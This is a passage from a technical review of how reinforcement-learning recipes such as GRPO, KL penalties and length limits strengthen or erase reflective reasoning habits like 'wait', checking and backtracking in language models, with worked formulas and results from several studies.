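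Even so, in the injected-error test, "wait" became a more reliable sign of an error during this run. The model could have become better at responding to errors while also picking up a lot of empty repetition, particularly on easy problems. The test was not designed to measure that repetition.

The training recipe made a large difference. After 400 steps, the released Olmo 3 run had raised the frequency of "wait" to 1.58 times the base model's rate, whereas Kou and colleagues' GRPO runs from the same base model had not raised it. Their runs ended at that point, while the released run continued and gained much of its increase later, so the final figures are not comparable. But by step 200, the released run was already at 1.24 times the base model's rate, while Kou and colleagues' run without a KL penalty was at 0.82. They did not vary the other parts of the recipe one by one, so nobody knows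 which of them caused the difference.

### Comparing the cases

The table lists these experiments alongside the main cases in which reflection was lost. The third column gives the RL task and whatever is known about the recipe.

| Model | Reflective data and stage | RL | Reflection after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SFT on 1,000 Countdown traces, five passes | Countdown; PPO, small KL penalty | Checking and backtracking grew; two other habits faded |
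| Llama-3.2-3B | Continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of web mathematics | Countdown; PPO, small KL penalty | Stayed frequent |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | SFT on traces from 4,000 Countdown puzzles | Countdown; GRPO, no KL penalty | Still frequent, with accurate checks on familiar puzzles |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | SFT on 36,100 search traces | Mathematics; GRPO variant, no KL penalty | More backtracks per answer, in much longer answers |
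| Olmo 3 7B base | Thinking traces in a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens | Mathematics; released recipe | "Wait" about 2.5 times as frequent |
| Olmo 3 7B base | The same | Mathematics; Kou and colleagues' GRPO, 400 steps | "Wait" about as frequent or slightly less |
| MiMo 7B base | Reasoning traces in pretraining | Released recipe | "Wait" about 1.3 times as frequent |
| Olmo 3 7B after instruction SFT | SFT on logic puzzle traces | Logic puzzles; GSPO | Checking grew; backtracking fell sharply |
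| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT on 512 short traces | Mathematics; Kou and colleagues' GRPO, 400 steps | "Wait" disappeared |

In the table, the models trained on the most reflective text kept their reflection, and the model trained on the least lost it. But the largest amounts were all used in mid-training or pretraining, so the effect of amount is confounded with the effect of training stage. No experiment here put the same reflective text into mid-training for one copy of a model and into SFT for another.

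The task is also confounded with the model. Llama-3.2-3B kept its habits on a puzzle where it reached only about 30% to 35% after RL without them. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost "wait" on mathematics, where it reached about 74% without the word. How useful reflection was in each case may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different traces, algorithms and length limits.

The experiments also measured outcomes in different units. A judge counted whole habits in the Llama-3.2-3B answers, Kim and colleagues counted backtracks per answer, and Kou and colleagues counted how often one word appeared per thousand tokens.

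The two rows for the Olmo 3 base model are the only pair in the table that share a model and earlier data but differ in RL recipe. They show that the recipe can determine whether a marker multiplies or stays about level. The other rows still provide counterexamples to some simple explanations. Reflection survived in Llama-3.2-3B after fine-tuning on only 1,000 traces, so many traces are not always necessary. It also grew in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct without a KL penalty, so the lack of one cannot be enough to erase it.

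## How the reward raises or lowers reflection

In nearly all of these experiments, RL rewarded a correct final answer, yet reflection grew in some and disappeared in others. The difference probably depends largely on whether reflecting makes a correct answer more or less likely than continuing from the same point without reflecting. A short calculation with the GRPO formula makes this precise.

### The GRPO formula

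GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The advantage of answer i in a group is

> Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m) / s

Here Rᵢ is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every reward is 1 or 0, m is the share of right answers and s = √(m(1 − m)). With 4 right answers out of 16, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

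The full objective multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and caps how much changing that ratio can increase the objective. It averages the result over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers in the group, and subtracts the KL penalty times a coefficient, β.

### Reflection as a single choice

Suppose that at some point in an answer the model either reflects, by writing "Wait, let me check", or carries on. It reflects with probability p. Its final answer is right with probability r if it reflects and d (for "direct") if it doesn't.

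The log-odds of reflecting, ln(p/(1 − p)), are easiest to follow because training can shift them freely in either direction. They are 0 at a probability of 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about −6.9 at 0.1%. An update based on one sampled answer changes the log-odds by A(1 − p) if the model reflected in that answer, and by −Ap if it didn't.

The average reward is m = pr + (1 − p)d. Answers with reflection therefore have an average advantage of (r − m)/s, which equals (1 − p)(r − d)/s. For answers without reflection, the average is −p(r − d)/s. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives

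> expected push = p(1 − p) × (1 − p)(r − d)/s + (1 − p)p × p(r − d)/s
>
> = p(1 − p)(r − d)/s

The sign of the push depends only on r − d. If the model reflects half the time and is right 40% of the time when it reflects and 50% when it doesn't, then m is 0.45, s is about 0.50, and the push is 0.25 × (−0.10)/0.50, or about −0.05. RL then makes reflection less common, even though the 40% of reflective answers that are right receive a positive advantage.

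If reflection helps, with r = 0.50 and d = 0.40, but the model reflects at this point only once in a thousand times, the push is about +0.0002. That is roughly 250 times weaker than if the model reflected half the time, and 98% of groups of sixteen answers would contain no reflection. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that RL hardly ever introduces "wait" into a model that lacks it. Training a model on synthetic reflection raises p, which strengthens the push in whichever direction the reward favours, so making an unhelpful habit common also makes it easier for RL to remove.

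The calculation is simplified. A real answer has many points at which the model could reflect, and reflection may help at some and hurt at others. The same weights control all of these choices, so discouraging "Wait" after a correct step can also make it rarer after an error. Both r and d change as the model learns. Because groups are small, chance can make a useless habit more or less common. Common optimisers rescale their updates, so a small gradient doesn't always produce a small change. Under the formula, a habit should fade more and more slowly as it becomes rarer, which doesn't explain why a marker would vanish completely.

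r and d describe two continuations of the same partial answer, not the accuracies of all answers with and without reflection. Those accuracies differ partly because models reflect more on problems they find hard.

### What makes reflection pay or not

Let a be the accuracy of the answer the model would give without reflecting. Suppose that reflection fixes a share f of wrong answers and spoils a share b of right ones. Then

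> r − d = (1 − a)f − ab

Reflection raises accuracy as long as a, the accuracy before reflection, is below f/(f + b), where f is the share of wrong answers it fixes and b is the share of right answers it spoils. If f is 20% and b is 5%, the threshold is 80%. Reflection then adds 10 percentage points at an initial accuracy of 40% and 1.5 points at 74%, but lowers accuracy by 2.5 points at 90%.

Reflection can stop increasing the reward even if the model gets no worse at it. RL also improves the model's direct answers, which leaves fewer and probably harder mistakes to fix, and more right answers to spoil. For reflection to stay worthwhile, the model has to mistake right answers for wrong ones less often as it improves. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, reflection made Gemini 1.5 Flash less accurate, because the model spoiled more than three right answers for every wrong one it fixed.

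A length limit lowers r further. Suppose reflection would raise accuracy from 50% to 60% if every answer could finish, but 20% of the reflective answers reach the limit first. If those answers would have been right as often as the rest, r is only 48%, and RL discourages reflection even though it would have helped under a longer limit.

Answer length can also have the opposite effect, because GRPO in its original form averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a long wrong answer receives little of the penalty. In the example where reflection lowers accuracy from 50% to 40%, if wrong answers with reflection have 3,000 tokens and all other answers have 1,000, the push on reflection is about +0.04 instead of −0.05. Reflection can therefore become more common during RL even if it makes the model less accurate. Not every recipe averages this way, which may be one reason recipes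 differ in how they affect reflection.

### One advantage for every token

GRPO gives the same advantage to every part of a response, including a mistake, the "Wait" that follows it and the correction. In a worked example in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, a model answers 7 × 8 with 54, rejects it, tries again, gets 56 and stops. The paper gives the whole response an advantage of 0.5. Because 54 receives as much credit as 56, the net push on the model's tendency to calculate correctly is −0.099, while the pushes towards rejecting 54 and accepting 56 are both positive.

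Other answers in the group normally counteract this. If answers that immediately write 56 succeed more often than those that write 54, the average update favours 56. But the pressure to avoid mistakes weakens as the model gets better at recovering from them. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* addresses a practical version of this problem by removing the advantage from steps that the model had rejected. Otherwise, RL could make the model rely too much on reflection and write needlessly long answers.

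If a "Wait" makes no difference to the outcome, it should appear about equally often in right and wrong continuations, so on average the reward neither raises nor lowers its frequency. Its frequency can still change by chance or alongside other behaviors that do affect the reward.

### A theorem about unreliable checks

The same paper studies reflection in a form simple enough to analyse mathematically. Its transformers, with 1, 4 or 16 million parameters, solve multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles one step at a time. After proposing a step, the model labels it correct or incorrect. If it labels the step incorrect, it discards the step and tries again from the same position. Three numbers describe the model:

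- μ, its planning ability, is the probability that a proposed step is right;
- e−, the false-rejection rate, is the share of right steps that it rejects;
- e+, the false-acceptance rate, is the share of wrong steps that it accepts.

The probability that an accepted step is right is

> μ(1 − e−) / [μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+]

The paper proves that, with unlimited attempts, checking improves accuracy if e− + e+ is less than 1. This holds when the model accepts a larger share of its right steps than of its wrong ones, so judging better than chance is enough. In the terms of the injected-error test, e− is the false-alarm rate and 1 − e+ is the hit rate, so the condition means d′ is above zero.

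More attempts take more time, though. The average number of attempts per accepted step is 1 divided by the bottom line of the formula above. Suppose that μ is 0.8 and e+ is 0.1:

| | No checking | e− = 0.1 | e− = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of accepted steps | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Attempts per accepted step | 1 | 1.35 | 2 |
| Ten steps all right, unlimited attempts | 11% | 76% | 66% |
| Ten steps all right, at most 12 attempts in total | 11% | 27% | 1% |

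Frequent false rejections barely reduce the accuracy of a step, but they use up attempts. With a limit of 12 attempts and unfinished answers counted as wrong, checking raises the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points when e− is 0.1 and lowers it by 9 when e− is 0.4. Both cases easily satisfy the theorem's condition. False acceptances lower the accuracy of a step but let the model finish sooner.

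The trained models show how much false rejections matter. These are the results for multiplying numbers of six to eight digits, before any RL, for models that give each step a single label:

| Model size | μ | e− | e+ | Accuracy without checking | Accuracy with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 81.2% | 37.6% | 3.8% | 52.7% | 44.6% |
| 4 million | 77.6% | 23.6% | 2.4% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
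| 16 million | 79.6% | 13.9% | 1.4% | 65.2% | 76.7% |

The three models proposed correct steps about equally often and rarely accepted wrong ones. But the smallest model rejected many more correct steps than the other two, and checking made it less accurate. Its two error rates add up to only 0.41, so according to the theorem, checking should have helped.

Lack of attempts probably isn't the main reason, because the models could take up to 64 steps. The theorem also assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. In these tests, the model always gave the same label to the same step, so once it rejected a correct step, it would reject that step every time and could continue only by finding another one. Language models may have a similar problem if they repeatedly doubt the same correct calculation.

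The paper also considers the case where each failed attempt makes the next one less likely to succeed, and derives a stricter condition that guarantees a benefit. With μ = 0.8 and e+ = 0.1, this condition requires e− to be below 0.18, even for the mildest version of this decline.

### When going back helps

The paper also analyses backtracking, in which the model returns to an earlier step after several rejections. On long enough problems, backtracking beats trying again if the model rejects steps more often from a hopeless position than from a good one and makes enough attempts before it gives up on a position.

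Sudoku meets the first condition well because a grid that can no longer be solved often contains a visible conflict, but multiplication does not, since a wrong running total looks like any other number. On hard Sudoku puzzles, a 4-million-parameter model with detailed checks solved 5.2% without using the checks, 16.9% with retries, and 45.7% with both retries and backtracking. On hard multiplication problems, the figures were 43.4%, 47.6% and 42.4%.

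Checking and backtracking can therefore have different values of r − d in the same model. This could be why RL strengthened one and suppressed the other in Maniparambil and colleagues' experiment, although they didn't measure how much either habit contributed to success.

### Changing only the reliability of the checks

To find out how false rejections affect the frequency of reflection, the researchers trained a 4-million-parameter model that could leave its check empty. Whenever it wrote a check during GRPO, they replaced its labels with those of a perfect checker plus random errors, keeping e+ at 0.1 and setting e− to either 0.1 or 0.4. After 25 epochs, the model reflected on 59.8% of steps with e− at 0.1, compared with none at 0.4.

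Because the errors are random, the same correct step is much less likely to be rejected repeatedly than in the earlier tests. Unless chance played a large part in the two runs, the most plausible explanation for the difference is therefore the extra attempts that checks require, which is also the paper's explanation. The result also shows that RL can remove checks that would improve accuracy if the model had unlimited attempts.

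Reflection also depended on how varied the model's attempts were. Without the artificial labels, GRPO made optional checks much more common in multiplication when the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1.25, but checks remained rare at a temperature of 1. Rejecting a wrong step doesn't help if the next attempt repeats it. GRPO also did little to increase checking in the 1-million-parameter model, which had not benefited from checks before RL.

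### Whether RL improves the checks themselves

In the controlled experiment, the model couldn't change its error rates. When it could, RL reduced false rejections, often by making the model accept more wrong steps. These are the changes during GRPO on the same multiplication problems, for models that had to label every step (the d′ values follow from the two error rates):

| Model size | e− | e+ | d′ | Accuracy without checking | Accuracy with checking |
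|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 23.6% → 1.8% | 2.4% → 55.5% | 2.70 → 1.96 | 56.9% → 73.6% | 62.2% → 77.0% |
| 16 million | 13.9% → 1.1% | 1.4% → 9.3% | 3.28 → 3.61 | 65.2% → 75.2% | 76.7% → 81.1% |

The smaller model ended up accepting more than half of its wrong steps. It checked every step both before and after RL, so counting the checks would not have revealed that they had become much less sensitive to errors. The paper concludes that RL mostly reduces one type of error while increasing the other. e+ rose in 20 of the 25 cases in which e− fell by more than five points.

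The 16-million-parameter model is a partial exception. It also accepted more wrong steps, but its false rejections fell so much that its d′ rose slightly. As unchecked answers improved, the benefit of checking shrank in both models, from 5.3 points to 3.4 in the smaller and from 11.5 to 5.9 in the larger.

Olmo 3 changed in the opposite direction when RL started from its base model. It wrote "wait" more readily after both right and wrong steps, and its sensitivity to errors rose. RL gave the tiny models a strong incentive to become lenient, because each false rejection forced them to repeat a step. A language model that writes "Wait" can confirm the step and move on, so a false alarm may add only a few tokens.

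### The two-stage hypothesis

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, published in January 2026, tries to explain why RL would teach a model to correct itself when imitation does not. It divides what the model does into sampling (writing a solution) and deciding (stopping or trying again). One network does both, so the division is only a way of analysing the model's behavior.

According to the hypothesis, sampling a solution and deciding whether to revise it receive the same advantage from the reward, but the KL penalty falls more heavily on sampling. An attempt may have hundreds of tokens and a decision only one, so the total penalty for changing the attempt is hundreds of times larger. RL should therefore be relatively free to improve the decisions, while the penalty limits changes to the solutions. The paper argues that SFT resembles a KL penalty with no reward to balance it, so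 it teaches the model to write reflective text but not when to revise.

To test this, the researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit ones, then gave them problems of other sizes, 100 of each. On three-digit by five-digit problems, the version trained with SFT on reflective traces scored 94% and the version trained with RL scored 92%. On three-digit by seven-digit problems, the SFT version fell to 4% and the RL version to 72%. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, they scored 0% and 34%.

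The researchers also estimated how often each model rejected its own wrong answers. The RL model still rejected about 40% to 60% of them on the harder problems, while the SFT model rejected almost none. Both usually accepted right answers. The paper combines these rates with the formula from the theorem about checks. If 20% of attempts are right and the model rejects half of the wrong ones, it ends up right 33% of the time.

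The paper concludes that RL generalised better mainly because it improved the model's decisions to accept or reject answers, but the paper's own formula suggests that better first attempts mattered more. On three digits by seven, the SFT model accepted nearly all of its attempts, so its first attempts can hardly have been right more than 4% of the time. The RL model reached 72% while rejecting about half of its wrong answers, so its first attempts must have been right about 56% of the time. Better decisions would then account for roughly 16 of the 68 points between the models, and better first attempts for the rest.

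Other results also conflict with the prediction that RL mainly improves decisions. When Kang and colleagues compared models before and after RL, nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. In the 4-million-parameter multiplication model, the share of proposed steps that were correct rose from 77.6% to 89.9% during GRPO, while the checks became less sensitive. Olmo 3 became more sensitive to errors, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but nobody has measured how much of its gain in accuracy came from better decisions.

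The argument about the KL penalty is also weaker than it looks, because the reward's effect adds up over all the tokens of an attempt, just as the penalty's does. Both apply to every token, whether it belongs to a solution or a decision, so a longer attempt doesn't by itself strengthen the penalty relative to the reward.

The claim about equal credit is sound, and it explains how rewarding final answers can teach a model when to revise. But if trying again usually wastes tokens or makes a right answer wrong, the same reward teaches the model to stop after its first attempt, as happened with Kumar and colleagues' models and the tiny model with a false-rejection rate of 0.4.

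### What a KL penalty can protect

A KL penalty pulls the probability of reflecting back towards its value in the reference model. For the single choice analysed above, the push becomes

> p(1 − p) × [(r − d)/s − β × change in log-odds from the reference]

The two terms balance when the log-odds have moved by (r − d)/(sβ). Suppose again that reflection lowers accuracy from 50% to 40%, so that (r − d)/s is about −0.2. With β = 0.1, the log-odds can fall by 2, which lowers the rate of reflection from 50% to about 12%. With β = 0.001, they could fall by 200, so in practice the penalty would not preserve reflection.

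A small penalty can still preserve a habit that hardly affects the reward. If reflecting lowers accuracy by only a twentieth of a percentage point, a penalty with β = 0.001 stops the decline after the log-odds have fallen by 1. This could explain why "wait" held up slightly better in Kou and colleagues' Olmo 3 run with a penalty of 0.001 than in their run without one. They did only one run of each kind, so the difference could also be due to chance.

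The penalty limits both increases and decreases in reflection, whether the reflection is useful or just empty repetition. Even a fairly strong penalty may not preserve reflection when reflecting lowers the reward. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* includes a β of 0.1 in its standard settings, and reflection still fell to 0.0% with unreliable checks. By the rough calculation above, either false rejections lowered that model's accuracy by considerably more than ten points, or the calculation is too simple for an answer with many checks.

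The coefficient alone does not show how strong the protection is. The reference model matters too:

- If the reference is the model as it was just before RL, the penalty protects habits from earlier training throughout the run.
- In *DeepSeek-R1*, the reference was periodically replaced with the latest model. After each replacement, the penalty protects whatever reflection is left. If the log-odds fell by 2 before each of three replacements, a habit would go from 50% to about 0.2%.
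- *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a penalty relative to the model that generated the current batch of answers. This limits sudden changes but doesn't protect older habits. In the paper's tests on models trained from scratch, GRPO without this penalty collapsed when the only reward came at the end, and errors increased during training.

Recipes also differ in where they apply the penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RL with a learned reward model usually subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO normally adds it directly to the loss. When the penalty is part of the reward, the penalties on later tokens also count against an earlier decision to try again. The analysis behind the two-stage hypothesis assumes the penalty is in the reward, although the experiment put it in the loss, with a coefficient of 0.001.

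### Which explanations fit the erased marker

When Kou and colleagues made "Wait," common in a small Qwen model through fine-tuning, RL removed it completely. The formula explains part of the difference from their unseeded runs. RL has far more chances to compare answers with more and less of "Wait," when a model writes it many times per answer than when it almost never does.

The length limit probably contributed, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the marker also disappeared under a much longer limit. The lack of a strong KL penalty would have allowed the marker to disappear but would not have caused it to. Kou and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001 in one of their Olmo 3 runs, and a penalty that small could not have preserved a marker that noticeably lowered the reward.

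Unreliable checking fits the result well. If "Wait," often led the model to doubt correct work or repeat its reasoning without progress, r would have been lower than d from the start, as it was for the tiny model that often rejected correct work. But nobody measured how often the seeded model's checking spoiled correct answers or fixed wrong ones.

Direct answers also improved a great deal during RL. With the longer limit, the accuracy of the version seeded with "Next," rose from 40.2% to 66.6%, close to the final 68.2% of the version seeded with "Wait,". Reflection may have helped early in training and hurt later. If so, the marker should have persisted at first and declined as direct answers improved, whereas it should have declined from the start if the checks were always bad.

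Another possibility is that "Wait," never had any effect. The base model rarely used the word in its original style of writing solutions, which a light round of fine-tuning had masked. If RL strengthened the original style because it worked well, the seeded openers would have disappeared along with the rest of the style learned in fine-tuning. This would explain why most uses of the neutral "Next," also disappeared when Kou and colleagues seeded that word, and why "Next," became more common in the runs seeded with "Wait,".

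The existing results can't distinguish bad checks from a mere change of style. Researchers could test this by taking partial answers from the fine-tuned model before RL, continuing each one many times with and without "Wait," and comparing how often the final answers are right. This would measure r and d directly.

In a related test on Olmo 3, Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after a correct step and looked for signs that the model revised it. According to their main judge model, "Wait," led to revisions more often than "Next," did, by 6.7 percentage points before RL and 15.3 points after it. If this is right, RL made "Wait," more likely to trigger needless revisions. But this judge missed most of the revisions people found, and the unreliable program for detecting changed values found no difference between the two words. Kou and colleagues therefore treat the test as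 inconclusive.

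## Why weak base models are the hard case

Developers have the most reason to add synthetic reflection to weak base models, because these models seldom reflect on their own. They may also be the least able to retain it through RL. But "weak" can mean several things, and these meanings lead to different predictions about what RL will do.

### Three meanings of "weak"

A base model can be weak in that it solves few of the problems used for RL. GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when every answer in the group is wrong. With groups of sixteen answers, this happens 72% of the time if the model solves the problem in 2% of its attempts, but only 3% of the time if it solves it in 20%. All-wrong groups don't discourage reflection, so whether it survives depends on chance and on what the model learns from easier problems. Low accuracy also means there are more mistakes for reflection to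 fix, which on its own should make reflection more useful.

A model can also be weak at noticing its own errors, which affects the reward directly. Suppose two models each get 30% of their answers right without reflecting. When the first reflects, it corrects 20% of its wrong answers and makes 5% of its right ones wrong, so reflection raises its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. The second corrects only 5% and makes 20% wrong, so reflection lowers its accuracy by 2.5 points. RL should strengthen reflection in the first model and weaken it in the second, even though they started out equally accurate.

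Finally, a model can be weak because its pretraining included little mathematics or little writing in which people check and correct themselves. Added reflection then has to compete with a different, well-established way of writing. The model may also know too little mathematics to find another way to solve a problem when it doubts its answer.

Comparisons between model families are hard to interpret because these weaknesses often occur together. Gandhi and colleagues provide some evidence that separates these weaknesses. Their Qwen and Llama models began RL on Countdown with similarly low accuracy, yet Qwen ended up about twice as accurate, so initial accuracy can't explain the difference. Before RL, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed more of the four habits overall than the small Llama but still backtracked very little, so a larger model does not necessarily have every habit that RL could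 build on.

### Llama and Qwen under the same RL

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) ran the same GRPO recipe on the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, using mathematics problems, a limit of 4,096 tokens and no KL penalty. Qwen's accuracy rose substantially and its correct answers grew steadily longer. Llama improved only slightly on some benchmarks and got worse on GSM8K. Its answers typically opened with the box meant for the final answer, then repeated themselves until they reached the token limit. Such answers get longer without containing more reasoning, and they give the model nothing to reflect on.

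Wang and colleagues tested whether different training data would help by mid-training Llama on 20 billion tokens from each of several mixes before running RL.

| Mid-training mix | Result after RL |
|---|---|
| Web pages from FineMath-4plus | Slight gain; answers again opened with a box and became repetitive |
| Web pages from MegaMath-Web-Pro | Large gain |
| 90% MegaMath-Web-Pro, 10% short worked solutions | No better than the web pages alone |
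| 90% MegaMath-Web-Pro, 10% long reasoning traces | Further large gain, but with sudden drops in accuracy and sharp increases in length |

The long traces are the closest thing here to synthetic reflection, since such traces often include checking and backtracking. They helped the most but also made RL unstable. Replacing 1% of the mix with ordinary instruction data did not prevent the collapse. A more detailed prompt made answer length grow more smoothly, but accuracy still fell late in training. Raising the length limit in stages worked. The limit was 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps, 4,096 until step 320, and 8,192 until step 400. The immediate danger for this weak model was therefore that its answers would grow uncontrollably long, rather than that it would stop reasoning at length.

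Wang and colleagues then trained Llama on a much larger scale. They used 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, followed by 20 billion tokens of one of three mixes. These are the scores of the 3-billion-parameter models before RL:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5% | 7.4% |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0% | 22.4% |
| Then a mix with short solutions | 63.3% | 31.4% |
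| Then a mix with short solutions and long traces | 64.4% | 30.8% |
| Then a mix with long traces | 56.1% | 25.8% |

Of the three final versions, the one trained on long traces scored lowest before RL. After RL, it roughly matched Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two were slightly behind, especially on hard benchmarks. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, however, the long-trace version finished slightly behind the others. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that small models benefit less from imitating long traces.

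Much of Llama's improvement came from the first 200 billion tokens, so mathematical knowledge probably explains much of its better response to RL. Wang and colleagues compared the versions by accuracy and answer length, but neither measure shows how often the models reflected or whether reflecting corrected anything.

### Memorising the answers

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, looked more closely at how Llama and Qwen respond to RL. In one experiment, they trained each model on only eight mathematics problems. They chose problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so Llama's problems were not too hard for it. They recorded the step at which the average training reward first reached 99% of its peak.

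| Model | Steps until the reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 by then |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |

Llama's accuracy on the training problems rose much faster than either Qwen model's, but its accuracy on new problems improved much less. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it was memorising answers. According to a judge model, the reasoning in Llama's correct answers supported the result much less often than Qwen's did. Llama's answers were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety was not the problem.

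In another experiment that supports this conclusion, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answer. Llama's reward rose almost identically at every replacement level up to 90%, but its accuracy on new problems was worse once half the answers were wrong. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics with 70% of the answers replaced.

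Memorisation could weaken reflection even where reflection would be useful. On training problems that the model has memorised, reflection has few mistakes to fix and many right answers to spoil, so it can lower the reward there while still helping on new problems. Because the reward comes only from training problems, RL would then discourage reflection that the model still needs on new ones. Once the model gets every training problem right, all the advantages are zero and RL no longer discourages reflection. Rahman and colleagues did not track reflection, so this is a prediction.

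The comparison between the families is flawed because the Llama model had been instruction-tuned and the Qwen models had not. Rahman and colleagues therefore experimented on the Llama-3.2-3B base model. They trained one copy on about 52 billion more tokens of mathematics and left another unchanged. They fine-tuned each copy in two ways on the same 43,500 problems, using either long reasoning traces or only the final solutions. They then ran RL under three difficult conditions: with only eight problems, with 70% of the labels wrong, and with the model's own majority vote in place of correct answers.

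| | Fine-tuned on final solutions | Fine-tuned on reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | No improvement, or worse | Modest gains with eight problems and with majority vote |
| After 52 billion tokens of mathematics | Modest gains with wrong labels only | Largest gains under all three conditions |

Rahman and colleagues say that continued pretraining on mathematics makes Llama respond to RL more like Qwen. Their results support this only for the copy that also learned from about a billion tokens of reasoning traces. Training on 52 billion tokens of mathematics alone did not have this effect. With the traces, the reward also improved for longer before levelling off, and the reasoning more often supported the answer.

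The fine-tuning dataset of traces contained almost four times as many tokens as the dataset of solutions. That difference is trivial next to 52 billion tokens of pretraining, but it may matter for the copy that had no such pretraining. The traces also included all the working, not just the reflective parts, so the gains may have come from learning to reason step by step.

### RL settles on one format

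Even if a weak model learns to reflect from its training data, RL may favour something else it learned. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, studied this by training models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters from scratch, so that they controlled all the pretraining data. The data combined mathematical documents with synthetic solutions in up to three recognisable formats. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, each in its own style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language.

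After pretraining on all three, the models wrote in a mixture of formats. Zhao and colleagues then ran PPO on grade-school problems with a reward for correct answers. Within one pass through the problems, the 150-million-parameter model wrote almost exclusively in the TinyGSM format, and its accuracy rose most during the switch. The 1-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data, switched to ordinary language instead, though before RL it had used that format least often and its TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate.

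Another pair of runs differed only in how many copies of OpenMathInstruct1 were in the pretraining data. With four copies, the small model wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format before RL. RL then moved it to the TinyGSM format, which was more accurate. With eight copies, the mix of formats before RL was similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but RL moved the model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format and accuracy fell.

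A developer who checked only how often each format appeared before RL would have expected the same outcome in both runs. The amount of training data evidently affected something those frequencies didn't measure, so how often a model reflects just before RL may be a poor guide to whether it will keep doing so. RL can also move a model towards a worse format, so a habit's disappearance doesn't prove it was useless.

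The winning format did not always completely replace the others. When Zhao and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, the small model kept some solutions in ordinary language and reached about the same accuracy. When they repeatedly fine-tuned the base model on its own correct answers, the mix of formats shifted only mildly, but accuracy improved less than it did with PPO.

Reflection is not quite a format in this sense, because a model can switch between code and prose and still check its work. Zhao and colleagues did not measure checking. The closest parallel to a format is synthetic reflection with a distinctive style, such as the sentences opening with "Wait," that Kou and colleagues taught a small Qwen model.

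In some models, RL can bring out habits learned earlier even when the reward carries no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. If something similar happens with reflection, a change in how often a model reflects during RL may be better evidence of what it learned in pretraining than of whether reflection helped.

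### Right answers that reflection overturns

Poor error detection is easiest to see when a model finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, calls this an "oops moment". The team was applying RL directly to the Qwen2.5-32B base model, using an algorithm called DAPO. In one trace, the model reached the right answer, 3507, then wrote "Wait, let me double check", added conditions that were not in the problem, and finished with 15. In another, it changed its answer from 11, which was correct, to 17 after re-examining the problem.

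Qwen Pilot describes these reversals as prevalent, but a weak model can have few oops moments simply because it seldom reaches the right answer in the first place. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) counts the share of all problems on which a model reaches the right answer and ends with a wrong one, so the rate also depends on how often the model reaches the right answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 40 of 100 problems before RL and ends with a wrong one on 4 of those, then reaches it on 80 after RL and ends with a wrong one on 6. The rate rises from 4% to 6%, although the share of right answers that the model later replaces with wrong ones falls from 10% to 7.5%.

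Correct answers are also lost for reasons other than reflection. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines 80 cases in which a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solved an AIME problem with a smaller token budget and failed with a larger one. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered and abandoned a correct answer. On one counting problem, it reached 220 within 4,000 tokens. With 8,000, it concluded it had probably overcounted and changed the answer to 198. The other 26 failures came from exploring a different path or from a general breakdown in the text.

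RL can create more opportunities for such reversals. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) separates checking before the right answer first appears from checking afterwards. Both kinds of checking increased during RL, as did accuracy. The paper attributes the unnecessary later checks to the equal credit that RL gives every token of a correct response.

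But more checking does not always do more damage. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) studies models that answer questions about videos, reflect, and answer again. Before RL, reflection lowered their overall accuracy. After RL with a reward for the final answer, reflection raised it, while first answers stayed about as accurate as before. The paper argues that first answers didn't improve because better corrections weaken the pressure to get the first attempt right. For example, if reflection corrects 20% of wrong first answers and ruins 5% of right ones, making first answers 10 points more accurate improves final answers by only 7.5 points.

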